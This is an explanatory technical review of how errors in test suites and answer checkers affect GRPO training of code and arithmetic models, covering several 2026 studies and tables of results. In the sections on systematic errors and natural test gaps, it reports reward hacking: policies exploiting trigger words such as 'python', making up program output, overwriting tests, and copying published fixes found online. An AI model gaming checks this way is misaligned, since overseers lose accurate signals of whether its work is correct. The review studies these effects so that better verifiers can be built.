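GRPO converts each program's reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update favours or discourages that program. The simple rule given earlier subtracts the group's average reward. The standard version, which Gupta and Joshi use in their survey, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

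```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)
```

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a program earns 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and two of eight programs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two that passed each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If only one program had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, since dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes.

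Now suppose that only one of the eight programs is correct, but the tests also accept an incorrect one. Both get an advantage of 1.73, so the false positive rewards the incorrect program and reduces the correct program's advantage by about a third. If the tests instead reject all eight programs, including the correct one, every reward is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

Over many groups, these accidents average out to something simple. A correct program's expected reward is the chance that the suite accepts it, which is TPR. An incorrect program's expected reward is 1 − TNR. The difference is Youden's index, a measure that statisticians devised for medical tests:

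```
J = TPR - (1 - TNR) = TPR + TNR - 1
```

A perfect suite has a J of 1. An empty suite and a suite with an impossible test both have a J of 0, even though each has one perfect rate. J is negative if the suite accepts incorrect programs more often than correct ones.

### What the theory predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. Let c be the share of the policy's programs that are correct. The average reward q and its standard deviation σ are then

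```
q = c × TPR + (1 - c) × (1 - TNR)
σ = √(q × (1 - q))
```

Subtracting q from each expected reward and dividing by σ gives the expected advantages:

```
correct program:     (TPR - q) / σ        =  J × (1 - c) / σ
incorrect program:   ((1 - TNR) - q) / σ  = -J × c / σ
gap between them:    J / σ
```

The gap determines how fast c changes. In the simplest case, where a program is just good or bad, the result is

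```
rate of change of c = η × (J / σ) × c² × (1 - c)²
```

where η is the learning rate. One factor of c(1 − c) appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of program before GRPO can compare them. The other appears because the same push changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. With perfect tests, the policy improves about 4.6 times as fast on a problem it solves half the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. A problem that it never solves stays unsolved.

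Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of correct programs rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, the reward gives no direction and accuracy only drifts.
- If J is below zero, training makes the policy worse, and accuracy falls towards zero.

According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their rule of thumb is that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

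This depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that the chance of an error depends only on whether the program is correct. Every incorrect program must be equally likely to pass, whatever its bug. Errors must also be, in effect, independent from one run to the next, whereas a real suite makes the same error every time it runs on the same program. The derivation further assumes small updates and groups large enough for their average to match q.

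Finally, it leaves out the KL penalty, which many training recipes use to stop the policy from drifting too far from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting model. A lower J weakens the reward's pull, so test errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing learning. If J is negative, the policy ends up worse than it started, but the penalty keeps it from collapsing completely.

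### J for the published test suites

The average rates that Cai and colleagues measured for each dataset give the following values. The gap is J/σ, the expected difference in advantage between a correct and an incorrect program:

| Tests | J | Gap if 10% of programs are correct | Gap if 50% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 0.572 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
| CodeContests | 0.667 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| CodeContests+, five runs per command | 0.732 | 1.91 | 1.47 |
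| CodeContests-O, first draft | 0.755 | 1.96 | 1.51 |
| CodeContests-O, iteration 3 | 0.803 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
| Perfect tests | 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

By the rule of thumb, training with the finished CodeContests-O tests would take about 17% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy than training with the CodeContests tests. Most of that reduction comes from the first draft, and the three revisions contribute a further 6%, approximately.

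HardTests has a much lower J than CodeContests, but the two have the same gap when 10% of programs are correct. HardTests accepts fewer correct programs and fewer incorrect ones, so its rewards are rarer and σ is smaller. The gap is J divided by σ, so the smaller σ offsets the lower J. The Dr. GRPO variant doesn't divide by σ, so the gap is J, and HardTests would be clearly worse than CodeContests at any success rate.

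These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts because they come from human submissions, not a policy's programs. They are also averages over problems, whereas GRPO compares programs only within a problem. An average of 0.8 can include problems where J is zero or negative. For example, if a problem's tests reject every correct program but accept a few incorrect ones, training on that problem favours the incorrect ones.

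### How many rewarded programs are correct

J doesn't show what share of the rewards go to correct programs, which is the figure that He and colleagues call precision. That share also depends on c:

```
                              c × TPR
share correct = ---------------------------------
                c × TPR + (1 - c) × (1 - TNR)
```

Suppose the policy writes 1,000 programs for a hard problem and 100 are correct. At their average acceptance rates, the CodeContests tests accept 85 of the correct programs and 166 of the 900 incorrect ones, so only 34% of the rewarded programs are correct. The finished CodeContests-O tests accept 89 correct and 82 incorrect programs, which raises the share to 52%.

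| Tests | 1% of programs correct | 10% correct | 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 4% | 34% | 82% |
| HardTests | 6% | 41% | 86% |
| CodeContests+, five runs per command | 7% | 47% | 89% |
| CodeContests-O, first draft | 8% | 47% | 89% |
| CodeContests-O, iteration 3 | 9% | 52% | 91% |

The policy can still improve when fewer than half of the rewarded programs are correct. In the CodeContests example, 166 incorrect programs are reinforced as strongly as the 85 correct ones, but another 734 incorrect programs fail and are penalized, so the average advantage of an incorrect program is still negative. Correct programs make up a larger share of the rewarded programs than of all programs exactly when J is above zero.

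The average is less reassuring if the same few bugs account for most of the 166, because the opposing pushes then affect different programs and don't cancel out.

**Hard problems need a high TNR** because most of the policy's programs are incorrect, so even a small false positive rate rewards many of them. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, it writes nine incorrect programs for every correct one. With a TPR of 90%, TNR must be at least 90% for at least half of the rewarded programs to be correct. At the same TPR, the required TNR rises to about 99.1% if the success rate is 1% and falls to 10% if it is 50%.

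Raising the true positive rate (TPR) helps much less than lowering the false positive rate. At a success rate of 10%, raising the TPR of the finished CodeContests-O tests from 89% to 100% would increase the share of passing solutions that are correct from 52% to 55%. Halving their false positive rate instead would increase it to 69%.

The refinement loop's gains show the same pattern. Over the three revisions, the TPR gain accounts for over two-thirds of the increase in J. But at a success rate of 10%, the TPR gain alone would have raised the share of correct programs by about 0.9 points, while the TNR gain alone would have raised it by 3.7 points.

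### Training with errors added on purpose

To test their theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on the real tests, then changed some of the results at random before computing the reward. They used groups of eight programs and no KL penalty, and trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems. They did five runs for each setting.

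The base model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems. In the table below, the last column is a calculation from the theory. It gives the expected gap in advantage at the start of training for groups of eight, as if the base model solved every problem 12.8% of the time:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points | Calculated gap at the start |
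|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 2.26 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 1.38 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.19 |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and got worse when J was negative. The sizes of the gains also roughly followed the calculated gaps.

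The collapse at slightly negative J doesn't fit as well. The model lost nearly all of its ability, although the calculated gap is less than a third the size of the smallest positive gap. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. These answers automatically score zero, which would add false negatives and push J down further.

**False positives reduce the gain more than false negatives** at the same J of 0.3, to 1.8 points rather than 3.2. The standard deviation of the rewards explains at least part of this difference. When the tests reject 70% of correct programs but accept no incorrect ones, only about 4% of programs earn a reward. When they accept all correct programs and 70% of incorrect ones, about 74% do. The rarer rewards have a smaller standard deviation, so GRPO magnifies them more. In a very large group, the gap in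 average advantage between correct and incorrect programs would be 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives. The two gaps are closer in groups of eight, because about 73% of groups in the false-negative case contain only zeros and have no effect.

The theory predicts that this ranking reverses on easy problems. If all the errors are of one kind, false negatives do less harm than false positives when the policy solves a problem less than half the time, and more harm when it solves it more than half the time. Rad and colleagues instead connect their result to formulas for the last stage of training, but these imply the opposite ranking. Without false negatives, the share of incorrect programs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but with them it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Those formulas apply once a policy solves nearly everything,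 a rate far above 13%.

The experiments were too short to test whether errors affect only the speed of learning, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the effect is limited to speed. It describes training two small models on grade-school maths problems with added false positives and false negatives, while varying the number of answers sampled per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. However, the extra computation went into sampling more answers, not into the longer training that should close the gap under the theory.

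### How much random flipping training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much more tolerance of test errors. They trained on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests, and rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, each group had a fixed chance of having all its pass/fail results inverted. Inverting a proportion p of the groups gives a J of 1 − 2p.

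The following results for the model Qwen3 8B come from the September 2026 revision. The scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, and the model scored 48.7% before training. "Late" is the average of two fixed checks near the end of the main training period:

| Groups inverted | J | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% | 88.4% |
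| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 59.9% | 35.5% |

Inverting one group in five lowered the late score by only 0.6 points. With four runs per setting, the true effect could range from a 2.9-point loss to a small gain. With half the groups inverted, the best score was still above the starting point, although in theory the model should have learned nothing. This is probably because answers without code got a small penalty that was never inverted, so the model could still learn to produce code.

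Longer training may be one reason for the greater tolerance. These runs went through the problems about 33 times, compared with twice in the experiments by Rad and colleagues. If errors mainly slow learning, the extra passes give the policy time to catch up.

Another reason is that the errors inverted whole groups. This reverses every advantage in an affected group, so the average update keeps its direction as long as fewer than half of the groups are inverted. Errors on individual programs mix up the ranking within a group. In a comparison with fewer runs, Plesner and colleagues found that the best score for Qwen3 8B fell from 90.1% to 88.6% when they inverted 10% of whole groups, to 86.4% when they inverted the results of 10% of individual programs, and to 85.4% when they inverted 10% of individual test results.

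All three settings have the same J of 0.8, so J alone can't explain the difference. The standard deviation probably accounts for some of it. With pass-or-fail rewards and one correct program in eight, the expected gap is about 2.4 for inverted groups but 2.0 for inverted programs, because individual errors make rewards vary more within a group.

A test suite's errors are more like errors on individual programs than inversions of a whole group, because a suite would invert a group only by rejecting every correct program in it and accepting every incorrect one. The 20% figure therefore overstates how many errors a suite can have.

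Tolerance of wrong rewards also differs between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flipping. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

### Maximising J or avoiding false positives

Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early, because extra training doesn't help if J is zero or negative. They add that false positives are especially dangerous at a given J.

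The original April 2026 version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* went further and advised developers to raise precision even if that lowered recall (TPR). The evidence came from replacing the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one marked failing code as passing much more often.

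The September revision withdrew this advice. Each judge had only one training run and was measured on programs written by the policy it had trained. Precision depends on how many of those programs are correct, so a weaker policy lowers its judge's measured precision.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their design could not separate the effects of the two kinds of error. A false positive event turned every failure in a group into a pass, and a false negative event turned every pass into a failure. Either event alone gave all the programs in the group the same reward, so the group provided no training signal about correctness. Both events together reversed every result in the group. Swapping the two rates therefore did not change the expected training signal.

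The comparison by Rad and colleagues is therefore the more direct evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. It covers only one small model, which solved few of the problems, and the theory predicts that false positives do the most harm in such cases.

This matters for the refinement loop, which stops when TPR reaches 95% and TNR reaches 90%. A suite that just meets both targets has a J of 0.85. Swapping the targets would give the same J but a different training signal:

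| Targets | Share correct, if 10% of programs are correct | Gap at 10% | Share correct, if 50% are correct | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95%, TNR 90% | 51% | 2.19 | 90% | 1.70 |
| TPR 90%, TNR 95% | 67% | 2.49 | 95% | 1.70 |

For a problem that the policy rarely solves, the swapped targets are better on both measures. At a solve rate of 50%, both pairs of targets give the same gap, and above that the current targets give a larger one. Maximising J alone gives no reason to prefer either pair, and would also allow a TPR of 100% with a TNR of 85%, which is worse still for hard problems.

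The swapped targets would probably take more revisions to reach, because false positives are harder to repair than false negatives. The extra revisions may be worth making only for problems that are hard for the policy. Sampling some programs from the policy before building the tests would be a quick way to identify these problems, although some may become easy during training.

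## Why repeated test errors differ from random noise

The experiments in the previous section added errors at random, so a wrong program that passed once would often fail the next time. Errors in real tests repeat. If a suite for Backspace has only short strings, it accepts the hopelessly slow program every time the policy writes it.

Two suites can therefore have the same error rates and treat that program very differently. Suppose 10% of the policy's programs are correct, and each suite accepts all of these and 20% of the incorrect ones. The first suite makes its mistakes at random. The second always accepts the same fifth of the incorrect programs and always rejects the rest. GRPO's expected advantages would be:

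| Program | Random errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.60 | +1.60 |
| Incorrect, with a bug that the second suite misses | −0.18 | +1.60 |
| Incorrect, with any other bug | −0.18 | −0.62 |

J is 0.8 in both cases. When errors are random, training makes every incorrect program less likely on average, but when they repeat, it reinforces some incorrect programs exactly as much as correct ones. Further training doesn't correct this because those programs get the same verdict every time. Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise each time the policy returned to a problem, and they note that it doesn't represent persistent blind spots.

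Errors can also repeat within a group, since several of its eight programs may share a bug. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures within groups, based on 24,998 groups of eight answers. Under the survey-statistics formula the paper uses for correlated observations, eight such verdicts carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may reflect hard questions, however.

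### Planting repeated errors in an arithmetic task

Measuring the effect of such errors requires a task where the true answer is always known. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and then added faults to the checker. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question or the answer, as when a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, called the trigger. A random error keeps the same rate throughout training, but the rate of a systematic error can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid the answers that cause it.

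They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, without repeating any question, and then tested the models on 500 new sums:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
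| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. For instance, it stopped using the formula marker and then learned as usual. OLMo even did better with this error than with random rejections, which it couldn't avoid. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by adding repetitive words, and both then got better at the sums. But if a checker rejects every possible answer to a type of question, as a suite with an impossible test does, the policy can't learn from those questions.

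Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, they made up nearly all of the policy's wrong answers by about step 50. Nearly every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from, and accuracy plateaued.

The two words led to different results because the policy learned a whole style of answer along with each word. After "Certainly", it usually did the sum properly, so accuracy stalled at a moderate level. With "python", it wrote something resembling a Python program and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Accuracy collapsed, and the same happened in a run with the much larger OLMo3-32B.

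### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain these differences with two quantities that they measure before training. The trigger frequency is the share of the policy's answers that contain the trigger. The conditional advantage measures whether those answers tend to be better or worse than the others:

```
C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain trigger t
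```

A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would receive from a perfect checker. With two correct answers in a group of eight, as in the earlier example, A* is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for an incorrect one. C is then 0.58 if the trigger appears in one correct and one incorrect answer, and −0.58 if it appears only in incorrect answers.

They then trained OLMo separately with 51 three-word triggers, each of which appeared in 5–15% of answers at the start. Four examples show how the two quantities combine:

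| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two triggers were about equally common, so the checker started with similar error rates, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough for correct answers to replace the ones containing it. "Add the first" was just as rare but was associated with better answers, so it became more common as they did, until the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

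A lower starting error rate could lead to a worse result. Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss checker so that it accepted wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it. This removed some errors and added none, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided rule to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

The effect also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned the reward 80% of the time instead of always, training slowed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost normally. A test suite is close to the worst case because it accepts the same wrong program every time, except for the occasional program that runs close to the time limit.

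The same error can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault involving that word had no effect on it. But its accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted near misses at any tolerance except the smallest.

### Natural errors in the MBPP tests

A planted trigger is easier to exploit than most gaps in a test suite because the same word works on every question. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a separate project from RobustTests, Zhang (2026) studied existing gaps in a widely used dataset. Rajan had suggested the experiment, having shown in audits that suites accept wrong patches, but not what happens when a model trains on those suites.

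MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in one set of runs and the extra tests alone in the other. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the random seeds and the 400 GRPO steps with groups of eight. Zhang did five runs per reward with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, then repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In both sets of runs, Zhang used the extra tests to measure accuracy on 292 held-out problems. A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones.

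The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Zhang fixed the main analyses and thresholds before seeing the relevant data. Results from those analyses are confirmatory. The others are exploratory, and deserve less confidence because Zhang chose or defined them later. These are the main results for the Qwen model:

| Result | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy lost by training on the original tests | 0.20 points, upper bound 0.75 | Confirmatory |
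| Rank correlation between an audit before training and false positives during it | 0.80 | Confirmatory |
| False positives among rewarded programs, on problems the audit flagged and on the rest | 45.9% and 2.1% | Confirmatory |
| Extra training reward from the original tests | 8.37 points | Exploratory |
| False positives that were truly wrong code | 47.6% (interval 36.4–60.5%) | Exploratory |

In the confirmatory results, the upper bound on the held-out loss was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a small loss. But training raised accuracy by only 2.3–2.9 points on the held-out MBPP problems and 1.6–1.7 on those from another benchmark, HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the overall gain, so the result rules out a large absolute loss but not the loss of a sizeable share of the benefit.

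For the audit, the untrained model wrote 16 programs per problem. Zhang took those that passed the original tests and calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted fairly well which problems would produce false positives (wrong programs that earn rewards) during training, even after controlling for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama. The share does not measure how much harm the false positives will do.

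**The exploratory results.** The original tests rewarded about 58.8% of programs during training, and the extra tests 50.4%. This is the 8.37-point inflation, and it had no clear counterpart in held-out accuracy. False positives made up 8.8% of all the programs in the runs with the original tests, or about 15% of the rewarded ones. (The paper once describes the 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs, but its counts fit only the share of all programs.)

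Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that only 1,342 were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in MBPP+. One problem is to find the longest run of capital letters, but its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have the wrong expected answer. As Zhang found more of these faults, the share of definitely wrong programs fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. It was 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama, whose programs had the least thorough review.

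About 7% of the rewarded programs had confirmed bugs. The extra tests also made errors, rejecting some correct programs. This may have held back the runs that trained on the extra tests, so comparing the two suites may understate the harm done by the original tests.

### Why one error collapsed training and the other did not

The most important difference is probably how often the policy could repeat an error. In the arithmetic experiments, the same word earned a reward on any of 32,000 questions, and the policy wrote 256 answers at every step. A gap in an MBPP test suite can earn a reward only when training returns to that problem. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 programs per run, so each run visited a problem only about three times, which gave the policy little chance to learn a trick specific to that problem.

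Zhang's exploratory evidence suggests that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching new ones. The share of false positives among rewarded programs hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also compared 11 recurring errors with fresh programs from the untrained models. For nine of them, the untrained models' false positives produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The 55 truly wrong programs with the most common recurring error were all different, so the policy had not settled on a single program.

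The reward did favor exploiting gaps in the original tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed those tests, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to false positives.

In a confirmatory follow-up, Zhang tested whether longer training would increase false positives, training the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, and found no growth. The evidence is fairly strong for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the statistical test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time. Even these longer runs returned to each problem only about six times, compared with about 33 times in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues.

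Model size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since "python" caused a collapse in models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. It could still affect which natural gaps a policy finds. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, a 9-billion-parameter agent trained on software repositories. On a subset of tasks, newly written tests rejected about 19% of the agent's passing patches throughout training. That flat rate again looks like selection, but these runs also went through the tasks only two or three times.

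Agents with tools can also get false rewards in other ways. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes false positives that result passively from weak tests from those an agent actively seeks, for example by finding the published fix online. In the team's review of a Qwen-Turbo model's training runs, the agent retrieved parts of a solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Better test inputs would not prevent this, because the copied patch may be correct.

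Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the 58 studies in their review. The kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the error rate determines how much accuracy is lost. In one study, a language model judge tended to accept answers that began as if about to reason, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, models could overwrite the tests, but only two of eight learned to do so without first seeing examples. Wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy more gradually, by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

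The review classes the MBPP gaps as errors that a policy cannot exploit. The evidence does not establish this, because the policies did collect rewards for wrong programs, although they didn't produce more of them within 400 or 800 steps. The evidence for the wider pattern also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters.

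### Measuring the tests on the policy's own programs

Average TPR and TNR are therefore not enough to judge a finished suite. Suppose a Backspace suite accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one except those that use the slow method of trying every choice of letters. If 5% of the incorrect programs in the solution pool use that method, TNR is 95% and the refinement loop stops. If the policy then writes 10 correct programs, 30 slow ones and 60 with other bugs, the suite's TNR on these programs is only 67%, and three-quarters of the rewards go to the slow method. If the policy uses the same method on many problems whose suites lack large inputs, this error starts to resemble a trigger that works everywhere.

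The rates should also be reported for each problem, since changes that look small on average can be large for one suite. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, generated tests lowered one problem's false positive rate from 20.3% to 3.0% but also lowered its TPR from 100% to 80.5%. J fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, but at a success rate of 10%, the share of rewarded programs that are correct would rise from 35% to 75%. On another problem in the paper, the generated tests rejected most of the correct solutions, which would make that problem nearly useless for training.

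Adding Zhang's audit would take little compute. Testing sixteen programs for each of the 11,682 problems in CodeContests-O on suites of 40 tests would need about 7.5 million program runs, less than 2% of one round of the loop. Finding a stronger suite to compare against would be harder, since most contest problems have no equivalent of MBPP+. Researchers could combine the tests from several datasets, or compare programs with a brute-force solution on small inputs. Someone would still have to check a sample of the disagreements. About half of Zhang's apparent false positives were not confirmed bugs, and trying to fix them all would copy the faults of MBPP+ into the loop's own tests.

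An audit before training also misses some flawed suites, because with so few passing programs per problem, a suite can look sound by luck. Zhang also checked the programs written during training and found gaps in the suites for 74 problems that the first audit had marked as clean. The policy writes these programs anyway, so the only extra work is running them on the stronger suite. Repairs can focus on a small number of problems, because 18 of the 250 suites accounted for about half of the rewarded false positives. Once someone has checked their labels, the wrongly rewarded programs could be added to the loop's solution pool to guide the next revision.

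Measuring the pass rate on the stronger suite at intervals would show whether a bug is spreading. If that rate stays flat or falls while the training reward rises, the policy may have found a gap it can use repeatedly. The stronger suite could also occasionally supply the reward. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, the errors that had caused a plateau mostly just slowed learning. To prevent the collapse with "python", they had to use the checker on every second step, and in most cases the policy kept producing the trigger even when its answers were correct.

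## Whether better tests train better models

The most direct way to check a test suite is to train a model with it and see whether the model writes better programs. Several teams have trained copies of the same model with different suites and scored the copies on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding problems from recent contests. The score is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt.

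### CodeContests-O with a 7-billion-parameter model

Cai and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuned it on CodeForces-CoTs, a collection of worked solutions to Codeforces problems. They then trained a separate copy on each dataset with GRPO, using groups of four programs and the same settings every time:

| Model | All | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for reference | 29.33% | 57.52% | 23.98% | 2.70% |
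| Fine-tuned starting model | 25.05% | 58.91% | 13.33% | 0.61% |
| Trained on CodeContests | 27.10% | 64.66% | 13.55% | 0.77% |
| Trained on CodeContests+, one run per command | 26.52% | 65.08% | 12.19% | 0.10% |
| Trained on CodeContests+, three runs | 29.17% | 67.52% | 16.42% | 0.77% |
| Trained on CodeContests+, five runs | 29.61% | 64.37% | 19.93% | 1.17% |
| Trained on HardTests | 26.54% | 62.61% | 14.09% | 0.46% |
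| Trained on CodeContests-O | 34.57% | 70.42% | 26.56% | 2.45% |

The 9.52-point gain reported in the abstract is measured against the fine-tuned starting model. GRPO with the largest version of CodeContests+ already adds 4.56 points, so the 4.96-point lead over that version is a better measure of what the new tests contribute. Some of the 9.52 points may be unrelated to the tests. Fine-tuning used sequences of at most 8,000 tokens and GRPO allowed answers of 16,000, so the model may partly have learned to use the extra length.

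The starting model was also weak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose version of the same model, scores 4.28 points higher without any of this training. Only two of the six GRPO runs end above it, one by just 0.28 points. On hard problems, the instruct model scores higher than all six runs, including the CodeContests-O run.

Differences in the training problems probably explain little of the 4.96-point lead, because CodeContests+ and CodeContests-O draw on the same source and have almost the same number of problems (11,690 and 11,682). The other comparisons are less controlled, because CodeContests has about 1,900 extra problems, many of which Wang and colleagues had removed as unusable, and HardTests is a different collection.

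Luck is harder to rule out, since Cai and colleagues give one score per dataset and report no repeated runs with other random seeds. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has a higher TPR and TNR than CodeContests, yet the model trained on it scored 0.58 points lower, so differences that small in the table mean little. A lead of five points is harder to attribute to luck, but its size is somewhat puzzling. From the published TPR and TNR, the expected difference in advantage between correct and incorrect programs is only 10–12% larger with CodeContests-O than with the largest CodeContests+, but the model's gain was more than twice as large. The averages may understate the difference on the model's own programs, a few very bad test suites may have done disproportionate harm, or the run may have gone well by chance.

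The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the refinement loop either, because Cai and colleagues report no training run on the first draft of the tests. That draft already had a higher TPR than the largest version of CodeContests+ and about the same TNR, so training on it might also have produced a better model. The 4.96 points combine the effects of the first draft and the three revisions, and separating them would take at least one more training run.

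### CodeContests+ and the effect of filtering problems

Wang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that throws away groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more, and they averaged the LiveCodeBench score over 15 answers per problem:

| Tests | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
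| CodeContests+, high-quality subset | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

The gains are 0.7, 2.6 and 1.1 points. They may not come from better tests alone, because the high-quality subset contains only problems on which the CodeContests+ tests have a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%. Wang and colleagues write that both runs used the same problems, but they also write that they compared this subset with the original CodeContests, so it is unclear whether the model trained on the old tests saw the filtered problems or the full list.

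Filtering could improve the trained model even if the tests were no better, because it removes problems whose tests reject nearly every correct program or accept many wrong ones. It also changes the mix of problems the model trains on, since those with awkward constraints or several right answers are probably the most likely to fail the filter. Four training runs, using the old and the new tests on both the full and the filtered problem sets, would separate the effect of filtering from the effect of better tests. Even then, the comparison on the filtered set would favour the new tests, because the filter kept the problems on which those tests did well.

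An experiment with DAPO may also show less benefit from repairing old test suites than one with plain GRPO. If an old suite contains an impossible test, every program fails and DAPO discards the group, so the suite wastes computation but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction.

The filter's reliability depends on the labelled solutions used to measure each test suite. For some problems, Wang and colleagues used as few as ten correct submissions. A suite that rejects 20% of all correct programs has a 38% chance of rejecting at most one of ten, which would meet the filter's TPR requirement. With 100 submissions, it would almost never meet it.

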